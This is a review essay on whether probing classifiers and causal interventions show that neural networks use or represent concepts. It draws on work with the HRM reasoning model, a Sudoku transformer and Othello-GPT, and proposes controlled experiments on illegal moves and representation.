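*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness C, how fully it removes the target property, and selectivity S, how well it preserves other properties. Its reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and no completeness, so its reliability is zero. If removing one direction from HRM had a completeness of 0.05 and a selectivity of 0.99, its reliability would be about 0.10. Rodrigues and Kang don't report how well a new probe performs after the projection, so the completeness of their intervention is unknown.

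Removing one direction can be enough if it is the right one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses mean projection, which removes the direction between the average activation with the property and the average without it. The two averages then coincide, so a linear probe can no longer achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. One such projection removes gender from word vectors about as well as 35 INLP projections. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that mean projection and a related method, LEACE, are more targeted than INLP, which makes random changes to the activations as it removes the property.

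A probe's weights can point in a quite different direction from the one in which the signal moves the activations. In the earlier example of a signal s with noise n, the best probe had the weights (1, −1). Projecting out that direction turns (s + n, n) into (s/2 + n, s/2 + n), which still contains the signal. A later layer that adds the two activations gets s + 2n both before and after the removal. Mean projection would remove the direction (1, 0) and leave (0, n), which contains no signal.

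For HRM, researchers could try mean projection first and then INLP with 5, 20 and 50 directions, comparing each with removing the same number of random directions. If accuracy starts to fall faster than in the random control as newly trained probes fail, the original ablation removed too little.

### Copies and repairs

HRM could also lose one copy of a property and use another. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) found that language models store grammatical information redundantly, so a standard probe can rely on one copy and ignore the rest. The paper adds a dropout layer before the probe. This layer blanks random parts of the activation during training, which encourages the probe to use every copy. These probes revealed that question-answering models use grammatical information, which standard probes had failed to show.

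HRM can compute violations without the probed directions, because each cell's current digit is also in z_H and the digits determine every violation. The answers hardly changed after the projection, so the digits must have survived it, and the next attention layer could recompute the violations from them.

Other results from Rodrigues and Kang show that HRM can recover from far greater damage. Zeroing z_L in any single round they tested lowered cell accuracy by at most one point, but zeroing it in every round lowered it by 19.3. A test of only one round would have suggested that z_L doesn't matter. Zeroing z_H in the last round alone lowered accuracy by 26.0 points, to 55.8%. If the network had read its answer directly from the zeros, it would have put the same digit in every cell and got about 11% right. The updates in that round must therefore have rebuilt much of the answer.

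Elazar and colleagues saw a milder recovery in BERT. After they removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, describe how HRM might undo a small change. In one puzzle they mapped in detail, the network had two fixed points (states that further updates leave unchanged), one with the right solution and one with a wrong one. When they started the network near either point, it quickly moved there. A state that has lost one direction out of 512 may well return in the same way. However, on puzzles missing just a single row or cell, HRM kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time.

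Training a new probe immediately after the projection, and another after the next update, would show whether the state held a second copy of the information or the network rebuilt it. If the first probe works, the state holds another copy. If only the second works, the network has rebuilt the information. To prevent both, the researcher would have to remove the property from z_L and z_H after every update, including the last.

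### Violations or something correlated with them?

The three violation probes have almost the same direction. Probes for different properties, such as row and column violations, have an average cosine of 0.95 when trained in the same run, while probes for the same property trained with different random seeds average only about 0.71. Rodrigues and Kang interpret the common direction as a general signal of constraint violation. It could also be a signal that the network is failing to solve the puzzle, because its states on solved and failed puzzles lie in different regions and a solved puzzle has no violations of any kind.

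*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use features other than the concept's own, even under ideal conditions. Suppose an activation has separate features for a concept and for the network's task, and the concept features alone are enough for a perfect probe. A probe trained to maximize its margin will still give the task features some weight if they also predict the concept in the cases nearest the decision boundary.

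Removing the probe's direction then hurts performance on the task. Suppose an activation is (0.5, 2), where the first number is the task feature and the second is the concept, and the network's answer depends only on the sign of the first. If the probe's direction is slanted, say (0.6, 0.8), removing it gives (−0.64, 0.48) and reverses the answer. If the concept value is −2 instead of 2, removing the same direction gives (1.28, −0.96) and the answer stays the same. After the removal, the answer therefore depends on the concept, which had no effect on it before.

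Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on classifiers that they had trained not to use a particular concept. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other and was trained not to use the presence of negation words. INLP reduced it to random guessing whenever the presence of negation words was correlated with the task. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used negation.

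This criticism mainly concerns false positives, and HRM's result is a null. But the same weakness can produce a null if the probe's direction encodes a correlate that the network doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues propose a check that compares a probe's accuracy A, on cases where the usual correlation breaks down, with the accuracy A* of a probe trained without that correlation:

spuriousness = |1 − A/A*|

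If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25. In HRM, the useful cases are correct digits that are part of a violation and wrong digits that are not. A probe for row violations should also distinguish cells that break only the row rule from cells that break only the column rule within the same failed puzzle.

### Does HRM respond to violations?

Ren and Liu's wrong fixed points offer some evidence on whether HRM uses violations at all. They count conflicts on a board as

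E = Σ max(0, count(d,u) − 1)

summed over all digits d and units u, so a row with three 8s adds 2. At the wrong fixed point in the puzzle they mapped, E was at a shallow local minimum. On the way to the right solution, it first rose slightly and then fell to zero. A network that reduced conflicts step by step could get stuck in just such a place, but Ren and Liu warn that it is too early to say HRM does this. The network also stays on a board with obvious conflicts, which is hard to explain if it has a strong mechanism for detecting and correcting them.

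In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) found better evidence that HRM's updates follow the structure of the constraints. They calculated how strongly a tiny change in one cell's state would affect every other cell. In the low-level update, about 25% of this influence ran between cells that share a column but not a box, although such pairs make up only 7.5% of all cell pairs. But when they added random noise to one cell or removed single autoencoder features, the effects hardly followed rows, columns or boxes. They conclude that sensitivity to the constraints is a collective property of the whole state. If so, removing one direction could have little effect even if HRM depends on the constraints.

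The average change in cell accuracy may also hide effects on individual puzzles. Ren and Liu reported that the error on a single puzzle usually stays flat for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero. Relabeling the digits can change whether HRM finds the solution, and voting over nine relabeled copies raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Removing a direction might therefore break some solutions and lead to others, with little effect on the average. Counting the puzzles that switch from solved to unsolved and from unsolved to solved, and comparing both counts with the random control, would test this.

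To show that HRM doesn't use violations, researchers would need a probe that detects them clearly better than the base rate. They would then have to remove the information about violations so thoroughly that new probes, including nonlinear ones, couldn't recover it at any later update. If HRM's answers still didn't change, the best explanation would be that it doesn't use that information. But removing that much may be impossible without also destroying the digits that the violations depend on.

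### Removal and substitution

Barez and colleagues distinguish removal, which tests what happens when a network loses information, from patching, which tests whether the probed information is enough to produce the behavior. Patching can change a network's behavior even when removal doesn't. Suppose a network stores a property in three places, each +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and decides by the sign of the sum. On a "yes" board, removing one copy lowers the sum from 3 to 2, and overwriting that copy with −1 instead lowers it to 1, so neither changes the decision. An oversized patch of −3 makes the sum −1 and reverses the decision.

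Rodrigues and Kang's data show the same contrast for a whole state. Without intervention, the model got 78.3% of cells correct. Zeroing z_H in the last round lowered accuracy by 26.0 points, but replacing it with z_H from a different puzzle lowered it by 66.7 points, to 11.6%. That is about the share of cells that match by chance between two unrelated Sudoku solutions. The network was largely giving the other puzzle's answer, and it overwrote some of the clues. The same swap in the fifth round still lowered accuracy by 60.6 points, although eleven rounds remained. HRM can partly rebuild an erased state from the clues, but when given another puzzle's state, it tends to continue from that.

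The null result in HRM therefore doesn't contradict the large effects that Kniazev and Fijalkow obtained by substitution. They also used a different network and changed a different property, the presence of a digit in a unit. A closer comparison would use both removal and substitution on the same direction in HRM. For the substitution, the researcher would take a cell without a violation, set its value along the violation direction to one typical of cells with a violation, and check whether the network becomes more likely to change that cell's digit in the next round. Repeating this with an equally large shift along a random direction would show whether any response was specific to violations.

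## When does a successful probe show that a model has a concept?

Even if better controls confirmed that the Sudoku network computes and uses unit facts, it would still be unclear whether anything inside it stands for a candidate set, as a solver's pencil marks do. Philosophers call an internal state that stands for something a representation, though machine-learning researchers often use the word for any activation. Many philosophers hold that a representation can be wrong, as a pencil mark is when it lists a 5 where no 5 can go. This gives experimenters a test, because a probe that computes the candidates itself should often be right when the network is wrong.

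### From information to representation

A probe that predicts a property on new inputs shows that the activations carry information about that property. Under informational theories of representation, carrying information about something is representing it, so the activations also represent the property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that if those theories are right, nothing in particular stops a language model from representing the world.

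The second step is the weak one, because almost everything carries information about something else. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets but also about which ink the printing factory had in stock. Nobody would say that the map represents the ink. If carrying information were enough for representation, a network with random weights that kept a Sudoku's clues distinguishable would represent the solution.

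For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that a 5 is excluded only if the 5 really is excluded. If states represented only what they carried information about in this sense, they could never misrepresent anything. The mutual information that probes estimate allows for error because it is an average over many boards, so an activation can carry a lot of it and still be wrong about one board. But when a probe gives a wrong answer on a particular board, mutual information doesn't show whether the error comes from the network or the probe.

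### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that many philosophers accept into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

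Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. The first requires a probe with a low loss on unseen inputs. The second requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves probes for other properties almost unchanged. The model's output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switches to "was", the intervention has damaged something else.

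These two criteria roughly match "decodable" and "used". Neither requires the network to have computed the property, so a probe could meet the first by deriving candidates from clues the network has preserved. The third criterion helps with this because it focuses on inputs where the network fails.

Harding's example is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The model may be treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing other properties. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original activation misrepresented the word.

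The same test would work in Sudoku. Suppose the network is about to place a second 8 in row 2, and the unit probe's output for 8 in that row is "absent". The researcher shifts the activation towards "present". If the network then makes a legal move instead, its false encoding of 8 as absent was causing the mistake.

### Is misrepresentation the right test?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set different standards for a narrower target, internal states that mark sentences as true or false. The standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's first criterion and use to the second. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third criterion redundant for their purposes, because a model that can mark a claim as true can also mark it wrongly.

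Their other two standards, coherence and uniformity, guard against probes that find a stand-in for the intended property. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to detect whether a language model takes a sentence to be true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but adding negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", cut their accuracy to between 40% and 60%. Their answers were not coherent, because a sentence and its negation should get opposite values. Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.

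Coherence is useful for Sudoku because researchers can check it without knowing the right answers. On a legal board, the 8s in the top band occupy as many rows as boxes, since no two 8s share a row or a box. If the unit probes' outputs put an 8 in only two of those rows but in all three boxes, they don't match any legal board. If the network failed to take in a clue, the probe outputs for its row, column and box should all omit it. Those three outputs would be false but coherent, because they would all match the same board without the clue.

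Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion altogether, because a system can fail with an accurate representation and succeed with a partly false one. A driver who holds the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost even with a perfect map, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do fine by staying on them.

This objection affects only one possible result of the Sudoku test. If the network plays an illegal 8 while the probe correctly answers "present", the network may have a correct record that it failed to apply. But if the probe wrongly answers "absent" mainly when the network plays an illegal 8, the probe must depend on something that goes wrong inside the network. Researchers can use this second result whether or not they make misrepresentation part of the definition.

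### A failed guess of 5

In preliminary work on the Sudoku network, Kniazev noticed a case where a probe's output did not match the true board. The network had run out of easy moves and wrote a push token to introduce a guess. The cell with the fewest candidates, in row 6, column 7, could hold a 1 or a 5. At the push token, the probe classified 5 as still possible in column 7. The network guessed 5, reached a contradiction several moves later, and wrote a pop token and a second push token. The board was now back to its earlier state, with no 5 in column 7, yet the probe classified 5 as no longer possible there. After the network guessed 1, the probe again classified 5 as possible.

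A probe that tracked the true board would have given the same answer at both push tokens. One explanation is that after the failed guess, the network records that the whole column can't hold a 5, when only this cell can't. That would be false, since the column must contain a 5 somewhere, but it would help the network choose the 1.

Another explanation is that the network hasn't fully undone the failed branch. The token for the abandoned 5 is still in the sequence, so a running total of all placements would count it as if it were still on the board. A running total alone doesn't explain why 5 became possible again after the next guess, when the token was still there. But the probes were fitted at the end-of-clues marker, and a push token may shift their scores differently from a placement token. A leftover 5 could then move the score past the cut-off at one token and not at the next.

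The other digits in the failed branch could help separate these explanations. At the second push, the probes should read those digits as absent again if the network marks only its failed guess, but should read many of them as present if information from the whole branch is left over. If the network treats column 7 as closed to 5, it should also give lower scores to placements of 5 throughout the column. A lower score in row 6 alone would be expected anyway, because the training traces always try a different digit after a failed guess.

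This single example shows that the probe's answer can differ from the true board, but it can't show how often that happens or whether the network's moves follow the probe's answer. Researchers are also more likely to notice striking cases. Comparing the first and second push in thousands of traces would measure how often the probe's answer differs from the board.

### Scoring the illegal moves

A systematic test would collect the model's illegal placements, where the digit is already in the cell's row, column or box. Just before each one, the probe may classify the digit as ruled out, which matches the board, or as allowed, which matches the model's move.

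A probe that derives unit facts from the clues left in the activation can make the same mistake as the network simply because the activation no longer encodes the earlier 8. A second probe should therefore test whether that 8 can still be recovered from the same activation.

| Is the earlier 8 recoverable? | Unit probe's answer | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| yes | absent | the network went wrong after taking in the 8, and the probe follows its mistake |
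| no | absent | the network lost the 8, and the probe may still be deriving the unit fact itself |
| yes | present | the probe derives the fact itself, or the network has it but doesn't apply it |

The first row would be the best evidence that the unit probe reads a result the network computed. Getting that evidence requires a more accurate probe for cell contents than the current ones, which are right only about 80% of the time.

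The illegal moves also need a comparison group of blocked digits that the network did not play on similarly full boards. Suppose the probes wrongly answer "absent" before 60% of illegal moves, but for only 1% of the blocked digits in the comparison group. The probes' errors would then be closely tied to the network's. Only the first illegal move in each puzzle should count, because one mistake tends to cause others.

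A unit probe's agreement with an illegal move would be more informative at layer 4 than after the last layer. After the last layer, the probe can get its answer from the scores for the next move, so it would agree almost automatically. Harding's correction could then be applied, with an equally large shift in an unrelated unit as a control.

There should be enough failures to study. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network made at least one mistake in 2.5% of 150,000 test puzzles, or about 3,750. Some of these mistakes will be wrong digits that were legal when the network placed them. These are no use here, because the digit is on the board afterwards and a probe that detects it is correct.

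Common ways of scoring probes discard these cases. Shah and colleagues averaged their overlap scores only over puzzles that the network solved. Running the network on the solver's traces has a similar effect, because the solver then makes every move in the sequence.

### Othello-GPT as a precedent

Researchers have studied Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board in more detail than that of any other game network. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips it to the other color. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random legal games and another on championship games. The move ranked highest by the network was illegal 0.01% of the time in the first version and 5.17% in the second, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

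Memorizing games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time when tested on all openings.

The table gives the share of squares that their black/white probes and Nanda and colleagues' mine/yours probes got wrong, in the version trained on random games and in untrained networks.

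| Probe and labels | Untrained, range over layers (%) | Trained, best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 26.7–28.9 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 25.4–26.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | 63.0–66.1 | 0.4 |

The second row gives the most convincing comparison. The nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one on an untrained network, so it couldn't compute the board from the moves that such a network preserves. On the trained network, it got only about one square per board wrong.

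The untrained baseline in the third row is much less useful. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for only 47% of squares, so the baseline's error rate of 63% or more probably means the probe was badly fitted. The improvement to 0.4% is real, but comparing it with this baseline overstates how much of it came from training.

Much of the board is also easy to recover. The mine/yours probe classifies 90.9% of squares correctly after the first layer, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such probes succeed even on an Othello network with one layer. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention is enough to tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy, and that some heads attend only to one player's moves. A probe could therefore score well by assigning each disc to the player who placed it, which is correct unless the disc has since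 changed color. Scoring the probe only on discs that have changed color would be a harder test, much like scoring Sudoku probes only on digits that the solver has eliminated.

### Giving the network a false board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network's moves depend on the board state the probe reads by changing one square at a time. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe gave the square a different state, and repeated this in each later layer so that later computation couldn't restore the original. They then compared the network's top moves with those that would be legal on the altered board, counting every illegal or missing move as an error.

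| Intervention | Errors per board | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards reachable in play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues, boards unreachable in play | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc flipped | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc erased | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The unreachable boards are especially informative. No legal game could have produced them, so the network can't have learned the right moves for them directly. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results simply by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation.

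These experiments check the whole set of moves that the altered board allows, which is a more demanding test than the Sudoku patch's check of whether the top move changes. They also come close to meeting Harding's third criterion, since an activation that encodes a false board leads to moves that suit that board. But the researchers created the false encoding, so the experiments don't show whether the network's natural mistakes also come from encoding a false board.

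The championship version would be the better one to test, because the version trained on random games plays an illegal move only once in 10,000 times, which leaves few failures to study. The championship version plays one about once in 20 times, and its best nonlinear probe misreads 9.4% of squares, or about six per board. If the probe reads the network's own version of the board, many of the illegal moves should be legal on the board the probe decodes. Some would be legal there by chance, so researchers could compare the share with that for boards that have the same number of errors on randomly chosen squares.

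Li and colleagues also found that moderately sized nonlinear probes are less accurate on squares that have just changed. If the network itself is slow to update these squares, its moves should sometimes fit the old color of a newly flipped disc. If the delay is only in the probe, the network's moves should already fit the new board.

### A board or many local rules?

A probe can recover a complete board even if the network has no single method for computing one. Attempts to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT suggest that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. During a single forward pass, some parts of the network also strengthen the encoded board while others weaken it. A more compact algorithm could exist alongside these rules, but the evidence so far favors the collection of local rules.

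Nanda and colleagues found signs of this themselves. If the network always derived its legal moves from the board, it should get all 64 squares right in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about move 30, it sometimes got the full set of legal moves right before the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. The board still mattered late in the game, since changing the network's representation of it in 1,000 end games left an average of only 0.112 errors per board in the predicted moves.

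Local rules may also be the best this type of network can do. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a game move by move could take up to 60 layers. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to compute the board in parallel, and many small rules are a natural way to do that.

Whether such rules amount to representing the board depends partly on what one wants to explain. Yetman requires a representation to support robust behavior, but adds that robustness is always relative to a range of situations. Rules that give the right board in every legal game would be robust for Othello, but they may still be a poor basis for anything the network wasn't trained to do.

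*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) addresses that concern with an "inductive bias probe", a different kind of test from the probes discussed so far. Researchers repeatedly fit the trained network to small artificial datasets whose labels follow a supposed world model (a model of the situation behind the data), then examine how the network extends each pattern to new inputs. A network that has learned the world model should tend to treat inputs alike when they correspond to the same state of the world.

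*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) is more favorable to the original claim. It retested several language models with a method designed to avoid weaknesses in the earlier studies, and the models predicted single moves well after training on many games. This strengthens the case that the Othello-GPT result was not a fluke, but it doesn't settle the dispute over heuristics, because a good collection of local rules would also predict moves well.

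### What each side predicts for Sudoku

The two views differ on what happens when the Sudoku network makes an illegal move. If the network uses a shared record of facts about each unit, wrongly recording 8 as absent from row 2 should raise the scores for 8 in every empty cell of that row, and the unit probe should also report 8 as absent. If the network uses separate rules for each cell, the error may affect only one cell, and the probe may still correctly report 8 as present.

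Two boards that differ in only four clues would test how the network generalizes. Suppose four clues on the first board form a rectangle, with 8 and 5 in columns 1 and 4 of row 1, and 5 and 8 in the same columns of row 2. Swapping these 8s and 5s gives the second board. The swap changes four cells but no unit fact, because each row, column and box involved still contains both digits. The empty cells, their candidates and their solution stay the same.

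A network that uses only unit facts should treat the two boards alike. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the network on a few boards with a new label that depends on unit facts, then checking whether it applies the label equally to both boards in a new pair. A network that relies on rules about particular clues might not. The test also needs pairs that differ in a relevant unit fact, because a network that ignored the board would treat both boards in every pair alike. A failure would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning could teach the network a shortcut even if its original moves depended on unit facts.

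Kniazev and Fijalkow's results so far partly support both views. The middle-layer heads lower a blocked digit's score throughout a row, column or box, as we would expect if the model kept a shared record. But the last layer has separate naked-single neurons for each of the 81 cells, which looks more like a collection of local rules.

Researchers could test this division by withholding examples from training, as Li and colleagues did with Othello openings. They would train a new network without any puzzles in which the solver fills the cell at row 5, column 5 as a naked single. A network with a general rule for naked singles should still recognize them in that cell, while one that learns a separate rule for each cell should fail there and succeed elsewhere. The separate neurons make failure seem more likely. The unit probes for row 5, for column 5 and for the central box should still work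 as well as before, because the network would learn those units from other moves.
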